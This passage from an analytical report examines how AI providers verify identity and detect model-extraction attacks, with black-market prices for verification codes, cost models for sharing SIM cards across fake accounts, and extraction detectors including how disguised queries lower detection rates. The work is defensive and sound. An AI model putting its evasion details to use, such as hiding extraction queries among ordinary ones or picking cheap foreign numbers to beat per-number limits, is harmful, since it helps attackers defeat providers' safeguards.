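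Identity documents also reveal nationality. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Claude subscriber living in New Zealand complained that Anthropic had suspended their account immediately after they submitted a Russian passport. Nobody has shown that the passport was the reason. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reports that some requests for identification follow suspicious activity, so an earlier suspicion might explain both the request and the suspension.

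### Businesses

For a business check, the customer gives the company's legal name, address and registration or tax number. The provider can compare these with official records and ask for documents and evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for the company. Anthropic also requires the applicant's own identity document. The check establishes that the company exists and that a particular person applied on its behalf.

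This check counts registrations, and one owner can register several companies, which is quick and fairly cheap in many countries. Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax ran a relay through a shell company shows why a provider needs to know who owns a customer as well as whether it is registered. Ownership matters especially to Anthropic because it doesn't offer commercial access to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A company's owner can also change after the check while its name and registration number stay the same, so the provider has to check ownership again from time to time.

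A sharing limit that suits individuals would be far too strict for a firm with 500 programmers. The provider can instead verify the organisation once, let it add employees as users, and apply volume limits and monitoring to the organisation as a whole, so that adding 100 users doesn't give the firm 100 new allowances. Agencies that build software for several clients are harder to accommodate, particularly if one employee can verify only one organisation.

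The paperwork is routine for an established company but harder for sole traders, informal research groups and founders who haven't registered a company yet. These may be the customers a provider wants to attract with free credit.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a way to count people without learning who they are. An issuer, which could be a government, checks that an applicant is a real person and hasn't already received a credential from it, then issues one for the person to store on a phone or other device. To open an account, the person sends the provider a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one.

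The person also has a different pseudonym for each service. The provider can recognise a credential that someone has already used on its service, so it can refuse to open another account for them and stop banned users from returning. It can't link the pseudonym to the same person's accounts elsewhere, even if it colludes with the issuer. In principle, this lets the provider limit accounts per person without collecting passports and selfies.

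One person could still hold several accounts under this limit, because Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist so that none has too much power. If a provider accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, each person could have up to five accounts. An attacker would then need at least 4,000 people to run a pool of 20,000 accounts, which would still be a great improvement for a provider facing pools of that size.

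The attacker could still pay those people to verify accounts for it, whether with a credential or a passport. Adler and colleagues expect that "authentication farms" would emerge if a service accepted credentials without limits, with people proving their personhood and then handing over the accounts. They propose making credentials expire or requiring holders to authenticate again regularly, which would make lending a credential harder but not impossible.

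Other objections are that a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and that a hostile government could withhold them from dissidents. If issuers relied on government documents, people without them would again be excluded. Services could also trick users into uploading identity documents by pretending to renew a credential. The credentials are harder to apply to API sales, because each one is issued to a person, while many API customers are companies.

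A provider would lose the ability to look up a name during an investigation, but that may be a small loss, since the name on a fake account reveals so little. Low adoption is a more immediate obstacle. Worldcoin, the largest related system that Adler and colleagues mention, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, so a provider could offer this kind of check as an alternative to a passport but could hardly require it of everyone. Adler and colleagues disclose that several of them worked at OpenAI, whose head, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that initially developed Worldcoin.

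### Staged verification

With staged verification, a provider starts with a light check and adds heavier ones when a customer wants more volume, a stronger model or access to the model's reasoning. If 2,000 of its 100,000 customers need the heavier checks, it has to protect 2,000 identity documents instead of 100,000.

The large providers all do some version of this:

- OpenAI, as of August 2026, listed phone checks for a customer's first API key and for Codex, its programming tool, in the ChatGPT desktop app, according to OpenAI's *Phone verification*. It may require identity verification, business verification or both for certain products, features and models. A customer who fails keeps their existing access.
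- Anthropic checks everyone's phone number. In June 2026 a spokesman told reporters that identity checks were only for a small group of flagged accounts, as SC Media reported. By August, Anthropic listed certain capabilities and routine integrity checks among the possible reasons, and it had begun to verify businesses.
- Google, as of April 2026, staged access to the Gemini API by payment history. Google capped spending at $250 once a customer had linked a billing account, and at $2,000 after they had paid $100 and three days had passed since the first payment. After $1,000 and 30 days, the cap rose to between $20,000 and more than $100,000.

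Google's caps rise automatically, which is convenient for honest customers but makes the caps a weak defence against extraction. The customer receives $100 worth of answers for the $100, so it isn't a fee. At about a cent per answer, an attacker could buy 100,000 answers from a single account a few days after opening it. The caps do limit how much an attacker can buy with a stolen card on the first day, and an attacker who is banned loses the time spent building up a payment history.

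A more general weakness of staging by volume is that the attacker can use more accounts and keep each one below the threshold. Suppose a basic account costs $0.10 and gives 1,000 answers before the provider asks for a passport, while a verified account costs $50 and lasts for 10,000 answers. Basic accounts cost the attacker 0.01 cents per answer and verified accounts 0.5 cents, so the attacker uses only basic accounts and the passport check adds nothing to the bill. To make the costs equal, the provider would have to ask for a passport after just 20 answers. If a basic account cost $5, the provider could wait until 1,000 answers. The light check therefore has to add to the attacker's costs too.

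Staging verification by what the customer can access works better. If only verified accounts can use the newest model or see its reasoning, a pool of basic accounts can't collect those answers. The drawback is that honest developers have to pass the check before they can try the model. The provider also needs to monitor verified accounts, since a single unmonitored one would be enough to collect the answers.

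Some objections to identity checks are about applying them too widely. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that laws requiring AI companies to identify their customers would hinder speech and innovation and put privacy at risk. It also warns that firms might avoid ordinary cybersecurity work for fear of extra scrutiny. But it says such requirements may make sense in narrow cases, like early access to the most advanced systems for use in critical areas. A provider that requires identification only for its most valuable outputs would meet part of this objection.

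### The same check on every route

If an account costs an attacker $50 through the developer's own API and $2 through a cloud platform with equivalent access, the attacker will use the cloud platform. The strict check on the developer's direct customers then protects very little. The developer therefore has to include the same requirements in its agreements with cloud companies, or offer its most valuable outputs only through access routes that meet those requirements.

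The companies would also have to compare records, because a limit of one account per person on each of four routes still allows a person four accounts. Sharing records would prevent this, but it would also spread personal data among more companies. Personhood credentials could avoid spreading that data only if all the routes counted as one service, because a person would otherwise have a different pseudonym on each route.

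Discount programmes need the same attention. In February 2026 Anthropic announced stricter verification for education, security research and start-ups, but gave no details. Under a later offer, a verified principal investigator (the head of a research group) can add their team to a Claude plan. Checking one person is much easier for a university laboratory than checking twenty, but the other members then get access on the investigator's word. Limiting each team's size and total use would reduce how much access a dishonest investigator could pass on.

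### A table for choosing

Requiring two checks instead of one raises the attacker's cost, but it also excludes more honest people. If 5% of customers have no card and 4% have no suitable phone, requiring both excludes between 5% and 9%, depending on how much the groups overlap. A provider can exclude fewer people by accepting alternatives, as long as the easiest one still costs an attacker enough.

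| Resource | What it counts | After the account is sold | Main burden on honest users | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Card numbers | Each payment tests the card again | Excludes people without cards | Any paid use |
| Phone number | Phone lines | A new code requires access to the phone | Shared phones and reissued numbers | Free and low-volume accounts |
| Software fingerprint | Browser configurations | A change may reveal the sale | Tracking and shared computers | Linking accounts, never as the only check |
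| Hardware attestation | Genuine devices, if the system can tell them apart | The app can check again at login | Old or second-hand devices | Subscriptions used through an app |
| Identity document and live face check | People, if the provider compares applicants | A new selfie requires the original person | Sensitive data, missing or refused documents | The newest models, visible reasoning and high volume |
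| Business check | Registered companies | The provider must check ownership again | Sole traders and new firms | Organisations with many users |
| Personhood credential | People, up to one credential per issuer | Expiry limits how long a loan lasts | Few people have one | An optional alternative to an identity document |

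## Estimating the price of one fake account

Phone numbers are the easiest verification resource to price because suppliers openly sell codes sent to numbers they control. A supplier keeps thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, receives the platform's text message, and passes the code to the buyer, who never controls the number.

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which covers this market in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. They identified seventeen suppliers and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate average prices from four of them at a time, giving more weight to prices at which more codes are in stock.

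Over the year to July 2025, a verification code cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese phone number, $3.24 with an Australian one, $0.26 with an American one, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Prices also varied by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.08 for Shopify, $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

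The index includes at least one AI company, OpenAI, which COTSI's *Methodology* lists in the same group as AWS, whose free accounts are one source of cheap access to Claude. The university's announcement doesn't give an average for either, but the index's website shows each platform separately, so a provider on the list can look up the price of a fake account on its own platform.

An attacker can choose the cheapest country whose numbers the provider accepts, so a provider shouldn't rely on the average price for its home country alone. WhatsApp and Telegram are partial exceptions because their users can see each other's numbers, so someone posing as a local needs a local number. Only the provider sees the number behind an API account, so if it accepts both British and Japanese numbers, an attacker can pay much closer to $0.10 than to $4.93.

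Not every code works. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. If the buyer pays for failures, a $0.26 code costs $1.24 per success at the first rate and at most $0.29 at the second. The first rate was lower largely because that supplier used virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse internet telephone numbers, so codes that work on their sign-up pages probably cost more than average.

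Besides a code, the attacker needs an email address, an internet address that the provider hasn't blocked, and perhaps the solution to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. These used to be very cheap. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a set of 2014 slides by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, gave prices of $5 per thousand email accounts and $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved by people. Together they added about half a cent to the cost of each account.

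### Forged documents and cards

Prices for the other resources are older and less reliable. Mukherjee and Schmitt (2023) use $200 for a fake identity document and $25 to $300 for a fake credit card in their "Ghost Trilemma" paper on verifying that social media users are real, unique and where they claim to be. The document price comes from a 2015 Reddit thread and the card price from a 2020 web directory. Both are asking prices, so they don't show how often the goods would have passed a check. There doesn't seem to be a newer series for documents or cards comparable to the Cambridge index.

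The $200 estimate could be too high or too low. A live selfie check makes a forged card less useful on its own, while AI tools have made convincing images cheaper to produce. But the attacker may not need a forgery. Cheng reports that Indonesians received $1 to open Claude accounts for strangers, which is more recent and more relevant evidence than the Reddit thread. The final buyer presumably pays more than $1, because intermediaries take a share, but even if the price were $10, a provider that assumed $200 would overestimate the attacker's cost twentyfold.

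Mukherjee and Schmitt's own total also depends heavily on their other assumptions. They assume an attacker needs 3,100 fake users, and that each user requires, every month, four cards at $100 each, four documents at $200 each and $4,000 in pay. The total is $5,200 per user, or about $16.1 million a month, and pay accounts for more than three quarters of it. To estimate the cost when postal addresses are checked, they replace the monthly cards and documents with $1,500 in monthly rent and a one-time $200 document, which brings the total to about $17.1 million a month after the first month.

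They acknowledge that their model is linear, so every additional fake user costs the same. For rent, they assume that each fake user needs a separate address, but they also consider a limit of four people per address. Four fake users could then split the rent, which would save the attacker about $3.5 million a month.

### Why the price of a number doesn't multiply

Counting a separate phone number for every account also overstates the price when accounts can share numbers. Suppose a number costs $3 and supports three accounts, and each account costs a further $0.10 for things that accounts can't share, such as an email address. An attacker who wants 100 accounts needs only 34 numbers, so the total is 34 × $3 plus 100 × $0.10, which is $112. Counting a separate number for each account would give 100 × $3.10, or $310.

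Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, turn this into a general model. Let K be the price of one unit of the resource, m the number of accounts it can support, c the cost that each account must bear separately, and g the number of accounts. The total is then

- g(K + c) if every account has its own unit, and
- K⌈g/m⌉ + gc if accounts share units, where ⌈g/m⌉ means g/m rounded up to a whole number.

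The formula rounds up because the attacker can only buy whole units, such as phone numbers. The attacker needs at least ⌈g/m⌉ units, and that many are enough if the attacker uses each one to its limit before buying the next.

Subtracting the second total from the first gives a saving of K(g − ⌈g/m⌉), or $198 in the example. It doesn't depend on c, since the attacker pays c for every account either way. The ratio of the two totals does depend on c. Rounding up can only make the shared total larger, so that total is at least g(K/m + c). It follows that multiplying the full price by the number of accounts overestimates the cost by a factor of at most

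(K + c) / (K/m + c).

In the example this is $3.10 divided by $1.10, or 2.82. For 100 accounts the ratio is slightly lower, 2.77, because the 34 numbers could support 102 accounts and two places are unused. The factor can't exceed m, and it equals m only if there are no unshared costs, so a provider that allows three accounts per number can't be wrong by more than a factor of three in this way. If c were $3 instead of $0.10, the two totals would be $600 and $402, and the overestimate would fall to a factor of 1.49.

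The error can be much larger for a single additional account. The 101st account in the example fits on a number the attacker already has, so it costs $0.10 instead of $3.10, a 31-fold difference. The 103rd requires a new number and costs the full $3.10. This cost matters to an attacker who replaces banned accounts one at a time. If the provider keeps counting banned accounts towards a number's limit, the attacker will eventually need new numbers. If each ban frees a place, the attacker can keep using the same numbers and pay only $0.10 for each replacement.

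The choice of limit matters more when the resource is expensive. Maleki and colleagues show that when a provider raises its sharing limit from k to ℓ, the cost of a large number of accounts falls by a fraction that approaches

(ℓ − k)/ℓ × r/(r + k), where r = K/c.

If a phone number costs $3 and each account adds $0.10 in costs that it doesn't share with other accounts, the ratio r between the two is 30. Registering three accounts per number instead of one then cuts the cost of a large pool of accounts by about 65%.

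Maleki and colleagues apply this to a rule change by Tor, an anonymity network that runs on volunteers' servers. Tor limits how many servers can share an internet address, to make it expensive for one party to run a large part of the network. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to four and then to eight. There were 2,814 servers in the role the researchers studied, so an attacker who wanted a quarter of the total had to add 938. Raising the limit from two to eight reduced the number of addresses needed for those servers from 469 to 118. The attacker's cost fell by 25% if an address costs as much as running a server, and by 68% if it costs 20 times as much.

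Nobody has documented the true ratio of those costs, and Maleki and colleagues don't claim that anyone exploited the change. But Tor raised its limit because addresses were scarce, and in the model a higher limit helps an attacker most when addresses are scarce. An AI provider could face the same conflict if many honest customers had trouble getting a card and it therefore let more people share one.

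### When sharing starts to pay

There are several ways to pass a phone check, so the attacker can buy more than the one kind of resource considered so far and pick the cheapest combination. An attacker who needs one account can buy a single code, while one who needs many can buy SIM cards and register several accounts on each.

Maleki and colleagues work through this choice using prices from Thomas and colleagues' study of Google accounts. A code costs $0.14 and verifies one account. A SIM card costs $0.42 and, in their example, supports five. The unshared cost c, which covers a CAPTCHA and an email account, is $0.0057.

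Codes for three accounts cost $0.42, the same as one SIM card. Codes for four cost $0.56, so sharing a SIM card starts to save money at four accounts. In general, if K₁ is the lowest cost of supporting a single account and K₂ is the price of a shareable resource, sharing starts to save money at the first whole number of accounts above K₂/K₁, provided the resource can support that many. If there are several shareable resources, sharing starts to save money at the lowest of these numbers.

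The same calculation gives the sharing limit that stops the saving, which is one account below the point where the saving starts. With a limit of three accounts per number, a $0.42 SIM card replaces three codes that together cost $0.42, so the attacker saves nothing by using it. The provider can work this out from prices and limits without knowing how many accounts the attacker wants.

Buying a separate code for each of sixty accounts would cost 60 × $0.1457, or $8.74. If the attacker uses SIM cards instead, twelve are enough. They cost $5.04, and $0.34 of unshared costs brings the total to $5.38. An estimate based on single codes is too high by a factor of 1.62. Thomas and colleagues reported SIM prices from $0.14 to $0.42. At the lowest price, the sixty accounts would cost $2.02, and the estimate would be too high by a factor of 4.32. Only a limit of one account per number would remove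 the saving at that price.

Maleki and colleagues assumed that each SIM card could support five accounts, because Google has never published its limit. They chose five because 58% of the abusive accounts in the study used phone numbers shared by five or more accounts. If a $0.42 SIM card could support only three accounts, sharing it would save no money.

Market prices are consistent with sellers sharing phone numbers. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for $0.085 each, well below the $0.1457 it would have cost to make an account with its own code. But Maleki and colleagues say this doesn't establish the cause. Sellers might instead have found a cheaper kind of phone number, and there is good evidence that some did.

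### Which changes raise the attacker's cost

Maleki and colleagues compared several changes to the $0.42 example, letting the attacker switch to the cheapest combination each time.

| Change | Attacker's cost for 60 accounts | Honest user's cost for one account | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.38 | $0.1457 | 1.62 |
| Unshared cost rises by $0.01 | $5.98 | $0.1557 | 1.56 |
| Code price rises by $0.01 | $5.38 | $0.1557 | 1.74 |
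| SIM price rises by $0.01 | $5.50 | $0.1457 | 1.59 |
| Limit of four accounts per number | $6.64 | $0.1457 | 1.32 |
| Limit of three accounts per number | $8.74 | $0.1457 | 1.00 |

A more expensive code is the worst of these changes. It costs the honest user an extra cent and the attacker nothing, because the attacker is buying SIM cards. Raising the unshared cost affects the attacker, but every honest user pays it too. To reduce the overestimate to 1.2 this way, the provider would have to raise c to about $0.196, which would make an honest account 2.3 times as expensive.

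The honest user in this example is slightly artificial, since most people verify an account with a phone they already own. Some do buy codes. The Jerusalem Post quoted a supplier that counts "ordinary individuals concerned about protecting their personal data" among its customers, though the supplier has an interest in saying so. Raising the price of any resource is a poor defence if honest customers buy it and attackers have a cheaper alternative.

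A limit of three has drawbacks that the table leaves out, though it looks like the best option there. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that it restricts people who have good reasons to keep several accounts on one number. To enforce it, the provider must also store a link between each account and its number. The limit makes the provider's estimate correct, but an account still costs under 15 cents.

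### The example with newer prices

The inputs date from 2013 and 2014. Maleki and colleagues kept them because they found no newer study that reported code prices, SIM prices, reuse and unshared costs for the same service. As a check, they changed only the code price, using the Cambridge averages for the United States and Britain instead. The table's totals for sixty accounts come from applying their formulas to those inputs.

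| Code price | SIM price | 60 accounts, no sharing | 60 accounts, sharing | Sharing begins at | Limit that stops it | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, $0.26 | $0.14 | $8.74 | $2.02 | 2 accounts | 1 | 4.32 |
| US, $0.26 | $0.42 | $15.94 | $5.38 | 2 accounts | 1 | 2.96 |
| UK, $0.10 | $0.14 | $6.34 | $2.02 | 2 accounts | 1 | 3.14 |
| UK, $0.10 | $0.42 | $6.34 | $5.38 | 5 accounts | 4 | 1.18 |

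In the first row a SIM card is cheaper than a code even for a single account, so the total without sharing uses SIM cards. The totals with sharing are the same for both countries because the table uses the same old SIM prices. This is the table's main weakness, since a working SIM card in Britain or America may well cost much more than $0.42 today.

The results can still help in judging the limit of three accounts per number that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Suppose a SIM card costs $0.42 and a provider accepts only American numbers. Sharing each SIM card among three accounts costs $0.14 per account, compared with $0.26 for a code, and sixty accounts cost $8.74. If the provider also accepts British numbers, the attacker can buy British codes for $6.34 instead. In that case, lowering the limit from three to one would inconvenience families without costing the attacker anything. Excluding cheap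 numbers might work better, but it would also exclude honest customers who have them.

### Adding a second resource

Maleki and colleagues treat codes and SIM cards as alternatives in their example. If a provider requires both a phone number and a payment card, the attacker has to buy both, and the estimate needs a separate K⌈g/m⌉ term for each.

Suppose a usable card costs $25, the low end of Mukherjee and Schmitt's old range, and the provider allows five accounts per card. For 100 accounts the attacker needs 20 cards, which cost $500. British codes and the unshared costs add $10.57, so the total is about $511, or $5.11 per account. Multiplying the price of a single account, including a whole card, by 100 would have given $2,511, nearly five times as much.

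The card accounts for almost the whole price. Halving the price of a phone code would lower the total by about 1%, while reducing the card limit from five accounts to two would raise it to about $1,261. But the limit affects the price only if a card lasts long enough to be used for several accounts. Mukherjee and Schmitt assume that a fake card works for one transaction before someone flags it. In that case, an attacker would need one card for each account whatever the limit, and the $2,511 estimate would be correct.

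### How Google moved the price

The best evidence that a provider can influence the price of its accounts is the study behind the phone example, *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues, 2014). The researchers followed the black market for phone-verified Google accounts for ten months. They bought 4,695 accounts and, with Google's help, examined a random sample of 300,000 accounts that Google had disabled for abuse.

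In their slides, Thomas and colleagues put phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times the price of accounts without phone verification, but the verified accounts still sold for only $85 to $500 per thousand. All of the first 2,217 accounts the researchers bought worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. A buyer who needed accounts to last was therefore paying considerably more than the advertised price for each one that did.

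During the study, the market price fell by 30 to 40%. Sellers had found free internet telephone services that gave them a new number for each solved CAPTCHA. Another service allowed five forwarding numbers for each free number, and Google allowed five accounts for each forwarding number, so one solved CAPTCHA was enough for 25 accounts. This method, which no longer works, accounted for 60 to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January. A provider that calculated K from the price of a SIM card would have missed this method.

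In January, Google blocked the free numbers that sellers could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also set a limit of one account per number for all other internet telephone numbers that it knew of and for numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Prices then rose 43 to 67% from their lowest point, returning to their earlier level.

Thomas and colleagues say only that the original fall in price correlated with the supply of cheap phone numbers, and they had no similar market to compare it with. The reversal after Google's intervention makes a causal link much more plausible. Prices above $150 per thousand accounts stayed stable, which also fits a causal link, since those sellers may never have used the free numbers.

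The sellers adapted, but they didn't immediately regain their old advantage. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, one wholesaler of internet telephone numbers had supplied the numbers for only 12% of them, down from 80%. Some accounts used internet telephone services new to the researchers, and some sellers had run into Google's registration limit.

The action probably affected honest people too. Restricting the wholesaler's numbers was easy to justify because only 41% of registrations among its customers were good. At the other phone companies that sellers used most, including Indian and Indonesian ones, 91 to 99% were good. Limiting each number from those companies to one account would mostly have restricted honest users, many of whom may have shared a phone.

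Thomas and colleagues recommend watching the black-market price of accounts as an early warning that a defence is failing. An AI provider could do this by regularly buying a few accounts on its own service and checking how the sellers had verified them. It would need to be careful about legal risk and about funding the sellers, but the purchases would give it the price of a finished account, including the cost of labour and failures, which it might miss if it added up individual costs instead.

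Governments can also change the price. In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the large banks of SIM cards that suppliers use. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, suppliers suspended sales of codes for Russian numbers as of September 2025. Suppliers operating from Russia continued to sell codes for other countries. If attackers can choose among many countries, one country's law will probably help a provider little.

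### What the sharing model leaves out

Maleki and colleagues' model covers a single moment, so m is the number of accounts that a resource supports at once, but the resource may support many more over a longer period. If a provider's limit counts only open accounts, a phone number that supports three at a time can support 36 in a year if the attacker replaces them every month. A $3 number then costs about 8 cents per account instead of $1. OpenAI's earlier 90-day rule for identity documents would have spread the price of a $200 forgery in the same way.

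Asking for the resource again has the opposite effect. Thomas and colleagues found that abusive users typically had access to a phone number for less than an hour, compared with a month for honest users. Many sellers would therefore have struggled to receive a second code. Commsrisk, a website about risks in the telecoms industry, argues that repeated checks greatly increase the cost of keeping an account, because the SIM card has to stay in use. Commsrisk also reported that India ordered online communication services to tie each account to the customer's SIM card and to log out web users periodically. In the model's terms, repeated checks lower m over the life of the resource and may also raise K.

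A resource can also support accounts on several services. The Cambridge researchers say that one SIM card can be used for hundreds of platforms, and that suppliers recover its cost from popular services like Facebook and Telegram before making a profit on the rest. This helps to explain how a code can cost $0.10 when the SIM card costs more, and it means that the price of even the single code in Maleki and colleagues' example partly reflects sharing among many buyers. An AI provider can limit each number to one account on its own service, but it can't stop the supplier from selling codes for the same number to attackers of other companies. Raising the price of a SIM card by $1 might therefore add only a few cents to the price of an AI account.

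The formulas assume that prices stay the same however much the attacker buys. A large order could use up the cheapest stock or earn a discount. Price changes before elections give a rough idea of how prices respond to demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, and the Cambridge researchers think demand from influence campaigns was the likely cause. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where buyers can use numbers from any country. Suppliers keep millions of codes available for Britain and the United States. Although that stock covers many platforms, an order for the almost 25,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba seems unlikely to raise the price more than modestly.

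Of the factors Maleki and colleagues omit, detection is the most likely to help the defender. They assume that the provider accepts every account, and don't consider what happens when it notices that several share a phone number. A provider that catches one of five accounts on the same SIM card can investigate the other four, and perhaps close them before they have sent many queries.

That risk could cancel the saving. In the $0.42 example, an account on a shared SIM card costs $0.0897 and one with its own code costs $0.1457. If the separate account yields 1,000 answers before blocking, the shared one has to yield at least 616 to be as cheap per answer. If a provider used shared numbers to find and close accounts sooner, the yield could fall below that level, making separate codes cheaper per answer for the attacker. But the provider can't assume that everyone on a number is working together,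 because a family sharing one phone looks the same until the provider examines what its members ask the model.

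## Detecting extraction and blocking the account

A provider's main evidence about an account is the list of queries the account has sent. A detector converts each query into numbers, calculates a score for the whole list, and compares the score with a threshold. If the score exceeds the threshold, the provider blocks the account or investigates further.

The score has to cover many queries at once, because single extraction queries look ordinary. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested two existing methods that score text queries one at a time. They measured how often each method ranked an extraction query as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. DATE, a detector of unusual text, was right 49.5% of the time. The other method was right 70.1% of the time, using the Mahalanobis distance, which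 is how far a query lies from the average query after allowing for normal variation.

### Detectors for image classifiers

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed what they believed was the first general method for detecting the extraction of neural networks. PRADA measures how far each new query is from the same customer's nearest earlier query. For images, the distance depends on how much the pixel values differ. The researchers expected an honest customer's distances to form roughly a bell curve, so PRADA raises an alarm when a customer's distances deviate too far from that shape.

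This worked because attackers at the time had few real images and generated the rest. In one attack, the attacker trained a surrogate on a small set of images, then used it to change every pixel in each image by a tenth of the full range. Each round doubled the number of images. Each new image was about the same distance from the image it came from, so many of the distances were nearly identical and didn't form a bell curve. PRADA detected all the extraction attacks published until then, with no false positives.

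Two later detectors, both from 2021, looked for other differences between each user's queries and ordinary ones. VarDetect compared how a neural network encoded them, and HODA compared how hard they were for the model to classify.

PRADA detected a side effect of how attackers generated images, which attackers who send natural text don't produce. When Liu and colleagues applied PRADA's original procedure to text, it raised alarms on 51.6% of honest users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers', so it was no better than chance. SEAT, which was also designed for images and looks for pairs of similar queries, caught 15.0% of attackers and flagged 14.3% of honest users.

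### Comparing a window of queries with ordinary traffic

Liu and colleagues' detector tests whether a window of 1,500 queries, taken as a whole, differs from ordinary traffic. The queries can come from one account, several accounts or the entire service.

First, a language model converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. A function called a kernel then gives the similarity of any two queries, from 1 if they are identical down towards 0. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines these similarities to compare two sets of queries, X and Y:

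MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another, while extraction queries, which all target one narrow ability, have an average of 0.70. If the average similarity between the two sets is 0.45, the result is 0.50 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.30.

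The provider doesn't need any examples of attacks to set the threshold:

1. It draws 1,000 pairs of windows from past ordinary traffic and calculates the squared MMD for each pair. The threshold is the value that 95% of the pairs fall below.
2. It compares each incoming window with 20 windows of ordinary traffic and averages the results.
3. It flags the window if the average is above the threshold.

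Liu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.3% of windows, although 5% of ordinary pairs exceed the threshold. The rate is probably lower because the second step averages 20 comparisons, and an average varies less than a single comparison. When they used one comparison per incoming window, the rate was 5.3%.

They tested the detector on fourteen pairings of attack queries with ordinary queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and Wikipedia text. The ordinary queries included medical conversations with a chatbot, film reviews and news items. They also mixed attack queries into ordinary windows, as an attacker might do to avoid detection, and ran other detectors on the same windows:

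| Attack queries in the window | Windows flagged by MMD | By Mahalanobis distance | By PRADA, adapted to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% |

When attack queries make up 5% of a window, it contains 75 of them and 1,425 ordinary queries. The Mahalanobis method detects more of these windows than MMD, but it flags one in seven ordinary windows.

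The 0.3% may be too optimistic for a provider that scores accounts. Liu and colleagues drew their honest windows at random from whole datasets, whereas an account's queries come from one customer with particular interests. A law firm's 1,500 questions about contracts could differ from average traffic as much as an extractor's queries do. A provider could check this by running the detector on the query histories of customers it knows to be honest.

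It would also have more evidence than this detector, which uses only the text of the queries. Anthropic said in its February report that the volume, structure and focus of the extraction prompts differed from normal use.

The detector also depends on a clean sample of ordinary traffic. When attack queries made up 1% of that sample, the detector flagged 31.0% of windows with 5% attack queries, down from 59.7%. When they made up 5% of the sample, it flagged only 0.3% of those windows but 62.7% of honest ones, because the slightly contaminated windows now matched the sample better than the clean ones did. A provider could contaminate its sample this way by building it from all its traffic during a large extraction campaign. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with trusted data and controlling later updates. The provider can't keep using an old sample because honest customers' queries change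 over time.

### When the attacker disguises the queries

Liu and colleagues also tested two adaptive variants of one attack, MeaeQ, which selects Wikipedia text to copy a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one variant, the attacker penalised queries that would increase the MMD, and in the other, the attacker chose queries closer to ordinary traffic.

Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% with the first variant and 78% with the second. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. The disguise also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4% with the first variant and 67.1% with the second, and its agreement with the original model from 78.3% to 70.1% and 70.9%. Guessing gets about half of these reviews right, so the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing.

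That looks like a bad trade for the attacker, but it is one test on a small classification task. The detector was also unusually good at this pairing to begin with, compared with its average of 59% at a 5% share. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could choose from a larger pool of queries or paraphrase them. An attacker might also recover some of the lost accuracy by sending more queries, but that would take more accounts.

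### How long to wait before deciding

A long window gives the detector more evidence but gives the attacker more answers before the provider can act. Liu and colleagues compared windows of 100 and 1,500 queries on five of the pairings. When 5% of the queries were attack queries, the detection rate was 1.2% with the short window and 74.4% with the long one. When 10% were attack queries, the rates were 4.8% and 93.6%. Windows made up entirely of attack queries were easy to detect at either length.

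These rates give an estimate of the queries before blocking, which is the number of useful answers an account yields. Suppose the provider scores each window separately and closes the account at the first alarm. If it detects a fraction p of the windows, an account lasts for 1/p windows on average. Multiplying by the number of attack queries per window gives these yields:

| Window length | Only attack queries | 10% attack queries | 5% attack queries |
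|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 100 answers | 208 answers | 417 answers |
| 1,500 queries | 1,500 answers | 160 answers | 101 answers |

Hiding attack queries among ordinary ones greatly reduces the attacker's yield per account under the long window but quadruples it under the short window, to 417 answers. That is still far fewer than the 1,500 an undisguised attacker gets under the long window. Hiding is also expensive, because when attack queries make up 5% of the total, the attacker sends 20 queries for each useful answer. A relay avoids this expense because its other customers supply and pay for the ordinary queries. Liu and colleagues didn't test shares below 5%, which might give a relay a much higher yield.

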